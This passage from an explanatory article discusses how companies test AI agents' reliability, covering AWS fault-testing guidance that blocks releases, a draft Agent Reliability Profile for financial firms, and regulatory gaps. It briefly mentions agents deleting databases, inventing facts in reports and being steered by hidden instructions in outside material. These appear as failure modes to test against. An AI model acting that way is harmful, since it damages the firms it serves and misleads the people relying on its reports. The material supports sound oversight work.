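| Expected cost | €19,600 | €72,772 |

Faults affect 2% of invoices and account for 12.5% of failures but 79% of the expected cost. The 79% figure depends on the assumption that only faults lead to large losses. If one in a hundred failures with working tools led to equally large losses, faults' share of the cost would fall to 12.5%. The assumption is reasonable for duplicate payments, which often follow a lost reply, but much less so for deleted databases.

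### How companies use fault tests

Fault tests can be useful without predicting a success rate, because they can show that a particular safeguard doesn't work. A company can then delay the release until it does. Amazon Web Services recommends this approach in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of its guidance for building agents. Under this guidance, developers write down in advance, for each kind of fault, which fallback should start, how much lost capability is acceptable and how long recovery may take. They run the tests at least monthly, and a failed test blocks the new version's release.

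The guidance also recommends a quarterly exercise in which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises responding. This tests whether alerts reach the right people and whether they know what to do, which no score for the agent can measure. AWS advises running the fault tests away from live systems, unlike Netflix, whose engineers wanted real traffic. The guidance names throttled requests, failed machines and broken network connections as faults to test. A company that tested only these would learn little about plausible wrong answers. AWS rates the risk of skipping the practice as medium, and it sells the fault-injection service that the guidance recommends.

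Hsu and colleagues propose a similar gate for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Their working draft describes an Agent Reliability Profile, which documents one agent as a particular firm has set it up. The profile states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The tests include failures of tools, data and networks. They also cover some problems that fault injection leaves out, such as unclear instructions, hidden instructions in outside material and attempts to provoke prohibited actions.

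The profile doesn't combine the results into one score. The firm sets minimum requirements before testing, and failing a safety requirement blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high. For example, an agent that reviews possible financial crime must never invent facts in a draft report. Such requirements suit rare, severe failures better than R does, since an average would let many correct reports offset a fabricated one.

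Evidence in a profile also expires, in the draft's examples after one month or after a material change to the model, tools or controls. Each result must come with a statement of how closely the test matched real use, including its tools, data, response times and failure conditions. According to the draft, test environments leave out some of the complexity of production, so a profile supports a claim about the conditions tested but can't guarantee the same performance elsewhere.

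Financial firms have yet to adopt these profiles as a standard, and Hsu and colleagues found little in existing rules that would serve the same purpose. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. The risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST sets no metric or threshold for an agent's reliability. The EU AI Act requires robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems, but in their reading it leaves the operational reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured. In July 2026 Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners introduced SAFR, a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before allowing an action.
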